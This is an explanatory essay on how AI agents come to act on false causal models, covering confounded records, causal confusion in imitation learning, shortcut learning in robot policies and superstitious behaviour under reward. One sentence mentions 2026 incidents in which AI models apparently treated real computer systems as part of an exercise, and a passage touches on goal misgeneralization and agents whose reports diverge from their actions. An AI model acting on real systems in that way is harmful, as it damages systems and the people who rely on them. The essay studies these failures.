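# AI agents that act on false causal models: how to find, judge and correct them

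## What it means to act on a false causal model

An AI agent is a program that observes its surroundings, chooses actions and carries them out, often many in a row and with little human direction. It acts on a false causal model when it is wrong about what causes what and chooses its actions on that basis, with little doubt. A causal model here is any representation, explicit or implicit in the agent's behavior, of what else changes when something changes one variable. The model is false if it predicts the wrong result for at least one action the agent may take. Many agents that forecast events well will have false causal models by this standard, because predicting what happens next is a different task from predicting what one's own action will cause.

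### How agents learn to act

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to turn observations into actions, and in current systems it is usually a neural network. Behavioral cloning trains a policy to predict an expert's actions from recorded observations. For example, a network can learn to steer from hours of images recorded in a human driver's car, paired with the driver's actions, but it never gets to try its own steering and see what happens. In reinforcement learning (RL), the agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and training shifts the policy toward whatever earned more. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Reinforcement Learning* that this ties RL naturally to causality, because an agent that acts can sometimes estimate the effects of its actions directly. RL agents can still learn spurious correlations, which are associations in the training data that reflect no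 causal effect relevant to the task. The danger is greatest when the agent learns from old records or observes only part of its situation.

The problems with a false causal model tend to appear under distribution shift, when the situations an agent meets in use differ from those it met in training. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) treats many such shifts as interventions on the environment, in which something from outside changes a variable and whatever depends on that variable changes too. Some shifts, such as a biased selection of cases, do not fit this description. But when two variables are associated only because they share a cause, an intervention on one of them can remove the association, so causes should matter even to a developer who cares only about performance.

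### Graphs, confounders and interventions

A causal graph has a point for each variable and an arrow for each direct causal influence. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) uses an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The season influences how long a farmer's sprinkler runs and how much rain falls, and both make the pavement slippery. The season is a confounder of sprinkler and rain, which means it is a common cause that makes them correlated although neither causes the other.

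An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable from outside instead of observing its value. When the farmer turns the sprinkler on by hand for ten minutes, the season no longer influences the sprinkler, so the arrow from season to sprinkler disappears from the graph while the other arrows stay. Without the intervention, the sprinkler is more likely to run for ten minutes in some seasons than in others, but the farmer can run it that long on any day.

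### A cache restart that does nothing

Suppose a company's operators sometimes restart a cache (a store of temporary data) before they deploy new software. Half of all deployments fall in quiet hours. Operators restart the cache first in 80% of quiet deployments and 20% of busy ones. Deployments succeed 90% of the time in quiet hours and 50% in busy hours, restart or not. A thousand deployments then look like this:

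| Hours | Cache restart | Deployments | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | Yes | 400 | 360 |
| Quiet | No | 100 | 90 |
| Busy | Yes | 100 | 50 |
| Busy | No | 400 | 200 |

With a restart, 410 of 500 deployments succeed, or 82%. Without one, 290 of 500 succeed, or 58%. The whole difference comes from the hour, which influences both the operators' habit and the outcome. To find the effect of the restart itself, one has to weight quiet and busy hours by how common they are overall, and not by how common they are among the deployments that happened to get a restart:

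P(success | restart) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82

P(success | no restart) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58

P(success | do(restart)) = P(success | do(no restart)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70

An agent that learns from these records without the hour as an input will conclude that restarting the cache raises the success rate by 24 percentage points, when it actually has no effect. If the agent then restarts the cache before every deployment, its model will predict 82% success, but it will get 70%, the same as without the restarts, and each restart takes time.

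More records of the same kind do not help. Song and Cai (2026), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, prove that when a hidden factor drives both action and outcome, even the best possible predictor fitted to observations keeps an error once the agent intervenes. Measured as squared error, the excess is at least the squared difference between the observational and interventional predictions. For the restart, that is (0.82 − 0.70)², or 0.0144, however many deployments are recorded. In their example, a retail agent's records show payment updates followed by shipments. The agent can learn that sequence accurately and still predict the wrong result when it changes the payment module itself. In a system of linked modules, the error also passes between modules and may grow, shrink or cancel out. A record of the hour would help the cache agent, because it could then compare quiet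 deployments with other quiet ones. A batch of restarts chosen by coin flip would also help.

Researchers can make the same mistake. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) examines 1,240 runs of models, most of which received a causal graph. Pooled over three environments, worse graphs seemed to go with better predictions, because the environments differed greatly in size and in the scale of their errors. Within each setting, more accurate graphs went with better predictions, and under one evaluation the correlation reached +0.59. But the correlation was +0.69 for a model that never received a graph. The strength of the interventions in the data drove both graph accuracy and prediction quality, and with that strength held fixed, the correlation fell to −0.01.

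Current language models have a related weakness. *CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they can predict the effect of changing one thing, such as a civilization's treasury, in a saved game of the strategy game Freeciv. The effect is measured by running the edited and unedited copies onward and comparing them. A perfect answer scores 1 and a prediction of no effect scores 0. Nine of the eleven models tested scored below −0.3 in the main setting, although most got the direction of the effect right more often than chance. Skill at ordinary forecasting did not reliably carry over to this task. The models shifted their forecasts as much after placebo edits, which have little or no relevant effect, as after real ones. As in the cache example, they predict an effect where there is little or none, but they do so because they overreact to any mention of a change, rather than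 because of confounded records.

### Where a network's causal model is

Nobody writes a causal graph into a neural network, so claiming that the network has one takes some care. We also need to distinguish the agent's causal graph from the world's. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) retells a story about Louis, who sets out to kill his uncle and on the way, because he is nervous, runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. The world's graph has an arrow from hitting the pedestrian to the uncle's death, but Louis's graph lacks that arrow, and his graph explains what he did.

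*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) applies the idea to machines. It defines an AI's belief as a probabilistic statement derived from the AI's internal causal model, for instance that decision d leads to result y with probability 0.8. It calls an agent "grounded" when its model gives the right results for every decision in its environment, so an agent with a false causal model is not grounded. The internal model is meant to describe the agent's behavior mathematically, without any claim about the mechanisms inside the agent. In practice, there are three places to look for such a model.

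Some agents contain an explicit world model, a component that predicts the next state from the present state and an action. One can estimate the effect this component attributes to an action by running it with and without the action and subtracting the results. Low prediction error does not make this comparison unnecessary. In *Do-JEPA*, Resani and Shi (2026) built a synthetic system of four objects and three irrelevant variables that varied with the action in training. One model was designed to identify the single variable that each action affected, but it chose an irrelevant one in every test case. The model with the lowest prediction error did not represent which variable the action affected.

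One can also ask a language model what it believes, such as how likely success is with and without a restart, but its answer may be unconnected to what it does. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested this by giving each model sixteen differently worded questions and decisions about each of hundreds of cases in medical screening, the party game Werewolf and the forecasting of social-science experiments. For the strongest models, a single inferred degree of belief predicted the answers well, and one stated probability had more than 90% of that predictive power. Weaker models were less coherent and often required more certainty before acting when the same decision was worded as a bet. It is therefore reasonable to describe the best current models as having beliefs, at least in single decisions about a yes-or-no question, though this may not hold for long tasks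 with many actions.

The remaining evidence of an agent's causal model is how its choices change under interventions, which can be tested without access to the network or trust in the agent's reports. Observation alone is often not enough. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, a 2021 paper on probing agents, describes two agents in a corridor that always step the same way. Either could be copying the other, and watching them can't show which, but pushing one of them would. Bellot and colleagues give a medical example. Their AI knows exactly how well treatments A and B work in ordinary patients, helping 60% and 40% of them. Some patients then take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Under the true equations, A helps 80% of these patients and B helps 20%. A false internal model that matches the truth for every ordinary patient predicts 40% for A and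 80% for B. The AI's record with ordinary patients can't show which model it has, but the false model would lead it to choose the worse treatment for the new patients.

Enough interventions remove the ambiguity. Richens and Everitt prove that an agent which performs well under a sufficiently large set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model, and that one can reconstruct the model from its choices. The proof covers only tasks in which the agent's decision does not alter the environment, such as diagnosis, so it does not apply to the cache. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for agents that do alter their environment, if an agent reliably achieves goals made of many steps, one can recover from its policy the probability that an action in a given state leads to another state. The error shrinks as the chains of steps grow longer.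 For an agent as good as possible at chains of 101 steps, the error bound is 7 percentage points on a transition that happens half the time. On a transition that happens 1% of the time, the bound is 1.4 points, which is larger than the probability itself, so an excellent agent may still be badly wrong about rare events. The method recovers how the environment actually works, and it recovers what the agent believes about the environment only if we also assume that the agent acts nearly optimally given those beliefs.

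### What "confidently held" means

The cache agent may be certain that restarts help even though it gives a deployment only an 82% chance of success after one. The confidence that matters is its confidence in that effect, and each of the three places needs its own measure.

An agent with an explicit causal model is confident when it gives rival causal accounts almost no probability. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures for beliefs about an agent's current state that also apply to beliefs about causes. Entropy measures how widely the probability spreads over the possibilities. The value of perfect information is how much better the agent would expect to do if it learned the truth before choosing. Suppose a restart is as bad as losing 5 points of success, and the agent is 99% sure of the 24-point effect. It expects learning the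 truth to be worth only 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 points per deployment, so it will skip almost any check. But the restart actually has no effect, so learning the truth would save the full 5 points on each deployment.

When an agent states a belief, its confidence is the probability it reports that restarts help, but only if that report governs what the agent does. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a miscalibrated belief held in good faith from a report that does not reflect whatever drives the decisions. An agent's choices show its confidence in three ways: how great the drawbacks of a restart must become before the agent gives it up, what odds it accepts on a bet, and whether it skips a test that would take little effort.

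### Four failures that look alike

An agent that restarts the cache before every deployment may do so for quite different reasons.

| Failure | What is wrong | Everyday example | The cache agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of skill | The agent cannot carry out what it knows and wants | A learner driver knows the clutch must come up slowly and stalls anyway | Means to skip the restart and runs the wrong script |
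| False causal model | The agent expects an effect its action does not have | A man presses the elevator button five times to bring the elevator sooner | Expects 24 more points of success |
| Wrong goal | The agent wants something other than what it should | A taxi driver takes the long way round to raise the fare | Pursues restarts for their own sake |
| Biased reasoning | The agent reads evidence selectively, in favor of what it is already doing | A buyer set on a used car puts the engine's knocking down to cold weather | Dismisses a note that quiet hours explain the successes |

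The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. More practice will not correct a wrong goal, and a new reward may not correct a false belief about the cache. Okcu and colleagues similarly distinguish between a wrong belief about the present state, a preference for the wrong outcome and a failure to act on available information. In three cases from their grid-world experiments, a language model moved into a wall even though it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the wall blocked that direction, so better information would not have helped it.

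A false causal model is not always easy to distinguish from a missing ability, biased reasoning or a wrong goal. In *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026), a model's rate of safety violations fell from 15.6% to 2.0% once the unsafe action values lay inside its training range. Strictly, its causal model had been false for those values, but it lacked the ability to extrapolate to unfamiliar action values, and most of the violations disappeared once the test no longer required that. Biased reasoning can also produce a false causal model and then keep it from being corrected, which is one reason the 2026 incidents, in which AI models treated real computer systems as part of an exercise, are hard to classify. Wrong goals can be confused with false causal models in cases of goal misgeneralization, where an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal other than the one its reward was meant to teach.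 Ward and colleagues' account of intention suggests a test, which is to guarantee that the deployment will succeed without a restart, make sure the agent knows this, and see whether it still restarts the cache.

Those responsible for an agent do best to examine its training first, because agents learn false causes differently from demonstrations than from rewards. The standard case for demonstrations is causal confusion, in which a policy trained to imitate an expert relies on something that accompanies the expert's actions without causing them. The next questions are whether further experience will correct the error and whether a language-model agent tests its beliefs at all. If doubt remains, the next step is to change the agent's environment and watch what it does, then to separate false beliefs from wrong goals and compare what the agent says with how it acts. Those responsible need these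 answers to decide sensibly when the agent must check before acting and what retraining should change.

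## Finding false causes in agents trained on demonstrations

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) uses an invented example to introduce causal confusion, which it also calls causal misidentification. A network learns to drive by behavioral cloning, from images that show both the road and the dashboard, where an indicator lights up whenever the human driver brakes. The network predicts the driver's recorded actions very well, but on the road it brakes only when the light is on. The light comes on only after someone brakes, so the car does not brake for a pedestrian. A second network, trained on the same images with the dashboard masked out, drives well despite having less information.

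### Why the clone waits for the light

In the recordings, the driver sees a pedestrian and brakes, and the braking turns the light on. A moment later the pedestrian is usually still there, so the driver is still braking. The light and the continued braking share a cause, the situation and action of a moment before, but the light does not influence the driver. The season, the sprinkler and the rain have the same structure.

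Cloning teaches the network to rely on the brake light because the light predicts the driver's action so well. The prediction fails only in the first instant of braking, before the light comes on, which appears in only a tiny share of the images. Testing on held-out recordings does not expose the problem, because they come from the same driver and the light coincides with braking there too.

On the road, the network's own actions control the brake light. It has not braked, so the light is off, and because the light is off, it does not brake. In the recordings, P(brake | light on) is high, but P(brake | do(light on)) is just the driver's ordinary rate of braking, because switching the light on by hand would not change what the driver does. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a learner that correctly predicts the expert's response to all such interventions must have the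 right causal graph. The network is wrong about what made the driver brake, and it can make this mistake without modelling what braking does.

### More information, worse performance

De Haan and colleagues then deliberately produced the failure in five simulated tasks: MountainCar, in which a car has to rock its way out of a valley; Hopper, a one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. For each task they trained two kinds of clone with the same network design and demonstrations. One kind also received the expert's previous action, as an extra number in its input or, in the Atari games, as a symbol drawn on the screen. All the clones reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. As the number of demonstrations grew, the clones without the previous action approached the expert's reward, while those with it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or failed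 completely. In Pong, the clone that saw the previous action had lower held-out error but earned less reward when it played.

They also reproduce a result from Wang and colleagues' *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (2019), in which nobody had planted a misleading input. Two cloned drivers in a realistic video-game city differed only in whether they saw the car's recent path:

| Input | Held-out perplexity (lower is better) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
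|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the recorded actions. The driver with history predicted better and drove worse on every measure, although the collision counts varied a lot between runs.

*Imitating, Fast and Slow* (Qi, Abbeel and Grover, 2022) later tested the same idea by adding the previous action to the input of three simulated robots. The results for clones are not very informative because the clones were trained on very few demonstrations and hardly functioned even without the previous action. On Hopper, they averaged 127 without it and 209 with it, while the expert scored 3570. The paper also tested GAIL, a method in which the imitator also practices in the environment. Adding the previous action reduced GAIL's average reward on Hopper from 3506 to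 579, whereas de Haan and colleagues had found no significant effect on GAIL. Practice during training is therefore not a dependable safeguard against learning false causes.

Worse performance with more information is a warning sign that a policy has learned a false cause. The sign is useful because developers seldom expect it, but a policy can rely on a false cause without showing it. A single camera image does not show how fast the car ahead is moving, so a policy often needs some history, and the benefit of that history can hide the harm from the false cause. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports tests on six simulated robots that could sense positions but not speeds. Adding a second frame of history improved the clones in five of the six cases, even though those clones were relying on their previous actions.

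### Copycats and stopped cars

Wen and colleagues call this the copycat problem. If a driver waits at a red light for 50 frames and then drives for 50, a policy that always repeats the driver's last action gets 99 of the 100 frames right, but in a real car it would never pull away. According to Wen and colleagues, the problem arises when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the policy can recover the previous action from its input. Two successive camera frames are usually enough to recover it.

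Their test for it needs only recorded actions. They trained a small network to predict an agent's next action from its previous nine, once for the expert and once for the clone. The clone was easier to predict in all six tasks. On Hopper, the mean squared error was 0.0086 for the expert and 0.0011 for the clone. Across tasks, clones tended to earn less reward the more their predictability exceeded the expert's, and some clones of a running robot never started to move.

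In a related failure, called the inertia problem, a driving policy trained on demonstrations stops the car and then fails to start it again. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) reports this failure in a driving simulator. The policy receives the car's speed, which it needs to decide when to brake or accelerate. But a car that is standing still in one recorded frame is almost always standing still in the next, so the policy learns to apply no throttle when the speed is zero.

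Codevilla and colleagues trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, and the share of episodes that failed because the car stood still rose with the amount of data. Most of the best results came from 10 hours. The extra 90 hours were mostly ordinary driving in one simulated town, which strengthened the association between low speed and not accelerating without adding many cases that break it. They improved results somewhat by also training the network to predict the car's speed from the image, so that it depended less on the speed reading. In an unfamiliar town and weather, success rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets, but only from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, and some cars still got stuck.

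### Is the problem causal at all?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, argue that failures attributed to false causal models come instead from covariate shift, a distribution shift in which the right response to each input stays the same. In driving, feedback produces the shift because the policy's actions affect its later inputs. If the policy brakes once by mistake, its next input shows a car that was just braking, so it brakes again.

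Errors can compound quickly this way. Suppose a policy errs in 1% of the situations the expert meets, and a task has 100 steps. If each error stays isolated, the policy will make about one error per task. But if an error can lead it into situations that no recording covers, the worst-case bound on the number of errors grows with the square of the number of steps. Here that bound is 100² × 0.01 = 100, or an error at every step.

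Their objection to the word "confounder" is a technical one, and it is correct as far as it goes. A common cause distorts a prediction only if the learner can't see it, as the cache agent could not see the hour. In de Haan and colleagues' experiments, Spencer and colleagues argue, the previous state and action are in plain view. With unlimited data that covers every situation, and a network able to represent the expert's policy, cloning would recover that policy. They blame the failures on limited data or an unsuitable network, and distinguish three regimes by what it would take to correct them:

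| Regime | More demonstrations | A simulator | Asking the expert again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: the network can represent the expert's policy | Enough | Not needed | Not needed |
| "Goldilocks": it cannot, but the expert sometimes visits every situation the learner will reach | Not enough | Enough | Not needed |
| Hard: it cannot, and the expert never visits some of those situations | Not enough | Not enough | Needed |

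If the agent has learned a false cause, more demonstrations from the same expert should help slowly or not at all, because they mostly repeat the same association. A few questions to the expert should help a lot if they separate the suspected cause from the real one, for instance by showing the brake light on and the road clear. De Haan and colleagues' method uses such questions to search over possible causal graphs. It needed far fewer of them than DAgger, a standard method that asks the expert to label the situations the learner gets into. DAgger took hundreds of queries to reach similar rewards on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper.

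In support of their position, Spencer and colleagues show that plain cloning from 25 expert runs does well on standard benchmarks. It scored −107.8 on MountainCar, against the expert's −99.6, and 3258 on Hopper, against the expert's 3554. They also report getting reasonable results with stronger optimization and different networks when they repeated experiments in which others, including de Haan and colleagues, had reported weak cloning. Some of the reported failures were therefore probably due to poor fitting. The benchmark scores are weak evidence in the dispute, however, because de Haan and colleagues' clones also did well on these tasks when they did not see the previous action.

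The inertia result is harder to reconcile with the advice to simply collect more data, since ten times the data made that failure more common. Spencer and colleagues can reply that the extra hours did not cover the missing situations. In that case, both sides recommend collecting data in which the association does not hold. Both also correctly expect queries to the expert to help. On one of Wen and colleagues' simulated walkers, cloning scored 592, DAgger scored 701 after 100 queries and 2170 after 1,000, and the expert scored 2428.

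The dispute therefore matters most when the expert knew something that is missing from the recording. Spencer and colleagues concede that a hidden common cause would ruin cloning even with unlimited data. Recordings of people at work nearly always omit something, such as a siren the driver heard or a message an operator read on another screen, so assuming the easy regime would be unwise.

### A shortcut that more data cannot remove

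A case from November 2026 avoids the dispute, because the shortcut follows from how the developer sets up the problem. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) start from a robot that already has a large trained model, which they leave unchanged. When the robot is about to fail, a human operator takes over. From these takeovers, a small correction module learns what to add to the base model's action. Its training target is the operator's action minus the base model's action. Guo and colleagues prove that it is a mistake to show the module the base model's action, even though this seems natural because that is the action it is supposed to correct.

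If the base model intends to move a joint to 10 degrees and the operator moves it to 12, the target is +2. If the base model intends 7 degrees in nearly the same scene and the operator again chooses 12, the target is +5. A module that sees the base action can fit both cases by subtracting that action from 12. The subtraction is trivial, but the module has to learn the 12, which is the operator's entire action, from the camera images.

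The general proof is as short. Write b for the base action, h for the operator's action, x for the images and the robot's state, and Δ for the module's output. The module's error is

Δ(b, x) − (h − b) = [b + Δ(b, x)] − h

The right-hand side is the error of the policy b + Δ(b, x) when it is trained to clone the operator directly. Each possible module gives one such policy, and because b is among the inputs, subtracting b from any policy gives a module. The two training problems therefore have the same solutions, and the module learns to cancel the base model and replace it.

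This holds for a dataset of any size. In the brake-light case, enough unusual recordings could break the association, but here the base action is part of the target by definition. A large network trained on a great many takeovers might still clone the operator perfectly well. But a small module has to do it from a handful of takeovers, in just those situations where a far larger model has already failed. The theorem assumes that the module can represent any function and that training doesn't penalize large corrections. Guo and colleagues use such a penalty, so the theorem describes their system only approximately.

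Their experiments provide the evidence that the problem matters in practice. In a simulated task of placing a soft pad on a target, the base model alone succeeded 57.5% of the time. Adding a correction module that received the base action as input lowered success to 40.0%, and in many of the failures the gripper hovered over the target, moving slightly back and forth until time ran out. The remedy is to replace the base action in the module's input with only the length of the step it would make, which raised success to 95.0%.

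On a real robot that had to push three kinds of plug into a power strip, the full method used two hours of human takeovers to raise success from 3 of 30 attempts (10.0%) to 16 of 30 (53.3%). Retraining the whole base model on the same two hours gave 20.0%. The simulated comparison is better evidence about the removed input, because the real-robot test had few attempts and the full method has other new parts.

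### Robots that follow the camera angle

The base model in those experiments is a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Such models often learn crude shortcuts even though they start from networks already trained on pictures and text. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several of them on two simulated tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle, then tested them with the instruction for one task and the camera angle of the other. Two widely used models, π0 and π0.5, succeeded 70% and 66% of the time when the instruction and camera angle were paired as in training. With the pairings swapped, they never succeeded, and they attempted the task that went with the camera angle in 99% and 100% of trials.

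The training data does not fully determine whether a model follows a misleading cue. SmolVLA, a much smaller model trained on the same demonstrations, never followed the camera angle, but it did so in 45% of crossed trials after Gerigk and colleagues replaced its vision-language component with an earlier version from the same family. The component with the highest benchmark scores produced a robot that often followed the camera angle, so good general performance did not prevent the error. In the models the team examined closely, the image shifted the planned action toward the misleading cue in the early layers, and the models differed in how far the instruction corrected this in later layers.

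A model can also avoid the shortcut and still fail at the task. SmolVLA succeeded in only 10% of the crossed trials. On a real robot that had to put a cup on the left or the right, it never followed the cup's color when color was the only cue. But when the experimenters had also left a blue towel in the background of every "left" demonstration, it followed the cues in 27.5% of crossed trials, and the variant with the older component followed them in all of them. Both models had succeeded every time on familiar combinations. These tests cover only pairs of tasks, so they do not show how common the problem is in a model trained on hundreds of tasks.

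*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence of false causes in a larger collection, Open X-Embodiment, which contains more than a million robot episodes that many laboratories recorded separately. When told to put a spoon on a towel, three policies trained on it all reached for a can of Coke instead, a task that appears only in a different part of the collection. Xing and colleagues say this happens because each part has few scenes and tasks and the parts hardly overlap, so the background is enough to identify the part and, with it, the likely task.

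They measure this with normalized mutual information, which is 0 when the camera angle carries no information about the task and 1 when each fully determines the other. For two equally large parts that share no tasks or angles, it equals 4 / (C + 4), where C is the variety of tasks and angles within each part, in bits, summed over both parts. If each part has one task and one angle, C is 0 and the measure is 1. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common angles, combined freely, C is 8 and the measure is one third, but the angle still identifies which part an episode came from. More variety within the parts weakens the association, but removing it requires overlap between them.

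A small overlap in camera angles between tasks can be enough to stop an agent from using the angle as a shortcut. After training on two instructions, each filmed from its own angle, π0 succeeded in 20% of crossed trials on a real robot arm, where each instruction was paired with the other's angle. Xing and colleagues then added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both angles. Success rose to 75% and they no longer saw the shortcut, although the original two tasks still had one angle each. When they increased the number of camera angles from 2 to 10 but shared none between tasks, another model's success on crossed trials dropped to zero.

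Developers have not solved this problem. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to ignore incidental visual detail. The policy beat the best alternative by 11.4 percentage points on a benchmark of visual changes but still failed in about three out of ten trials.

### What to look for in a demonstration set

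Statistics on the recordings can suggest that an input is a false cause, but they can't confirm it. In de Haan and colleagues' MountainCar data, the misleading previous action shared 0.654 bits of information with the expert's next action, while the two true causes shared 0.707 and 0.377 bits. Once they took the preceding state and action into account, all three values fell below 0.03 bits, because the past almost entirely determined the present state. A standard algorithm for finding causes in passive data would have concluded that none of the three was a cause. The first six checks below therefore identify suspected false causes, and the last two require a trained policy.

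- Look for inputs that reveal what the expert has just done, such as indicator lights, speed, earlier frames or a log of recent commands. Some of them, like speed, also carry information the task requires, so deleting them has a cost.
- Work out how often simply repeating the expert's last action would be right. If the answer is 99%, overall held-out error means very little, and it is better to measure error at the moments when the expert changes action.
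- Check whether the training target contains one of the inputs, as it does when the target is a difference from another controller's output.
- Ask the experts what they knew that the recording lacks, such as the hour in the cache example.
- Count the combinations of task with camera angle, background, site and operator. Where each task has its own circumstances, add a few demonstrations that cross them before adding variety of any other kind.
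- Look for recoveries, such as a stopped car pulling away on a clear road or a gripper trying again after a miss. Experts who rarely make mistakes leave few of these.
- Train with and without each suspect input, and on a tenth of the data as well as all of it, then run the policies in a simulator or under supervision. Suspect causal confusion if an input lowers held-out error and worsens performance, or if a particular failure becomes more common with more data.
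- Compare how well past actions predict the next one, for the policy and for the expert. If the policy is much more predictable, it is probably copying itself.

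## Finding false causes in agents trained by reward

An agent that learns from reward can try an action during training and see what follows, which an agent trained by behavioral cloning cannot do. This helps only if the agent also sometimes skips the action, because otherwise it can't discover that the reward would have come anyway.

### Pigeons and coin flips

The psychologist B. F. Skinner, in *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), described an experiment on eight hungry pigeons. A clock swung a food hopper into the cage for five seconds at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, whatever the bird was doing. Six of the birds developed a clear habit. One turned counter-clockwise, another thrust its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads like pendulums. Skinner argued that a bird became more likely to repeat whatever it happened to be doing when the food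 arrived, and so more likely to be doing it when food next arrived. One bird came to hop from side to side, and after Skinner turned the clock off it hopped more than 10,000 times before it nearly stopped. Skinner called this a sort of superstition, since the pigeons kept up their habits "as if there were a causal relation" between the habits and the food, which would have come anyway.

Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the procedure with four pigeons and recorded what each bird did in every second between feedings. Just after food, when no more was due, the birds turned in circles, flapped their wings or walked along the wall. As the next feeding approached, they pecked at the wall around the food opening. This pecking is hard to reconcile with Skinner's explanation. In the early sessions, three of the four birds mostly kept their heads in the food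 opening, and food followed this behavior more often than any other. By that explanation, the behavior should have grown stronger, but pecking abruptly replaced it. One bird did not peck in any of its first seven sessions, then switched to pecking in the eighth. Timberlake and Lucas (1985) concluded that such habits probably develop from the pigeon's ordinary feeding behavior, which frequent food brings out.

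Skinner's explanation may therefore fit RL agents better than pigeons, because RL algorithms do make actions that came before a reward more likely. The comparison supports the claim that a reward can shape behavior that has no effect on whether the reward arrives. It does not show that an agent with a strange habit expects to lose the reward without the habit, or that accidental reward produced the habit. Some of the behavior may have come from what the agent learned earlier.

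In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) rewarded language models' answers by coin flip. In one test, they replaced the mathematical questions in the prompts with random text but kept the instruction to solve a math problem. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy never exceeded 23%. In another test, they trained two versions of the same model on identical answers with identical coin flips. The earlier version gained an average of 2.9 percentage points and the later one 13.7. The reward carried no information about which answers were right, so the effect of training depended on the model and the prompt, much as the pecking depended on the pigeon. Developers can also draw a false causal conclusion if they credit a carefully designed reward with an improvement that a random one would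 have produced too.

### Reward that follows an irrelevant action

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of many actions earned a reward. Language models often get a single reward at the end of a long task. *InT* (2026) describes a common way to distribute it. The model attempts the same task n times, and every step of attempt i gets the same credit, which is that attempt's reward minus the group's average:

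A_i = r_i − (r_1 + … + r_n) / n

Suppose the cache agent attempts a deployment eight times and succeeds six times, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Subtracting the average reward of 0.75 gives each step of a successful attempt +0.25 and each step of a failed one −0.75. If the agent restarted the cache in three of the successes and one of the failures, the restart gets 3 × 0.25 − 0.75 = 0 in total, which is correct for an action with no effect. But if it happened to restart the cache in four successes and no failures, the restart gets +1.

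Accidents like this cancel out over many attempts, so larger batches help. *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions* (2020) reports that its game-playing agents were prone to superstition because they received rewards and penalties for what other players did. The developers used larger batches to counter this.

Larger batches do not help if the irrelevant action tends to accompany a useful one. If an agent restarts the cache mostly in attempts where it also tests the software, training will keep giving the restart credit for the tests. Once the agent restarts the cache in every attempt, there are no attempts without the restart to compare with, and the restart's total credit is zero however useless it is. Long tasks make the problem worse. *GEAR* (2026) points out that a single reward for the whole task can reinforce harmful actions in attempts that succeed despite them,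 and discourage useful ones in attempts that fail. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) counts 56 methods that assign credit more finely, some of them to each tool call.

Poor credit assignment can lead an agent to learn unnecessary actions. In *"Superstition" in the Network*, Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to play Invest, a game in which it could give points to any of three bankers and get more back later. The green banker took 3 points and returned 5 after 30 time steps. In all five training runs, the agent learned to invest with the green banker, run to a far corner, wait there for the payout and run back to invest again. It would have earned more by staying next to the banker. Bontrager and colleagues think the agent first wandered to the corner by accident and was there when the points arrived.

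The corner differed between runs, as one would expect if the agent had settled on it by accident. But it was always far away, and the walk took about as long as the payout took to arrive, so the agent may have used the walk to time its wait without treating the corner as a cause. We can't tell which from its route alone. The agent also missed real causes. The other two bankers returned more points than they took, but only after 60 and 90 steps, and the agent soon learned to avoid them because it lost points as soon as it invested.

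### Features that depend on where the agent goes

An agent's behavior determines what data it gets, so a feature can accompany reward only because of where the agent goes. Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020), in *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*, compare this to predicting the sunrise from a rooster's crowing, which stops working in a place without roosters.

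They illustrate it with a small environment. From the start, one action leads straight to place C. The other leads into a corridor of n steps that ends at place B, but a single wrong action in the corridor sends the agent back to the start. B and C give the same reward. A learner has to predict the reward from two features. Feature 1 is on at both B and C, except that it fails with probability p. Feature 2 is always on at C and never at B.

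An agent that acts at random reaches B in one of every 2ⁿ + 1 episodes, or one in 1,025 for a corridor of ten steps. If p is 5%, feature 1 misses 5% of the rewards and feature 2 misses only about 0.1%, so the learner predicts better with feature 2. More episodes of random action don't change these proportions. But if the agent starts taking the corridor every time, feature 2 misses every reward. Volodin and colleagues therefore define the right causal model as the one that predicts best under the least favorable policy, and here that model uses feature 1. Feature 1 is the more reliable predictor by this standard, but one would still have to switch it off by hand to establish that it causes the reward.

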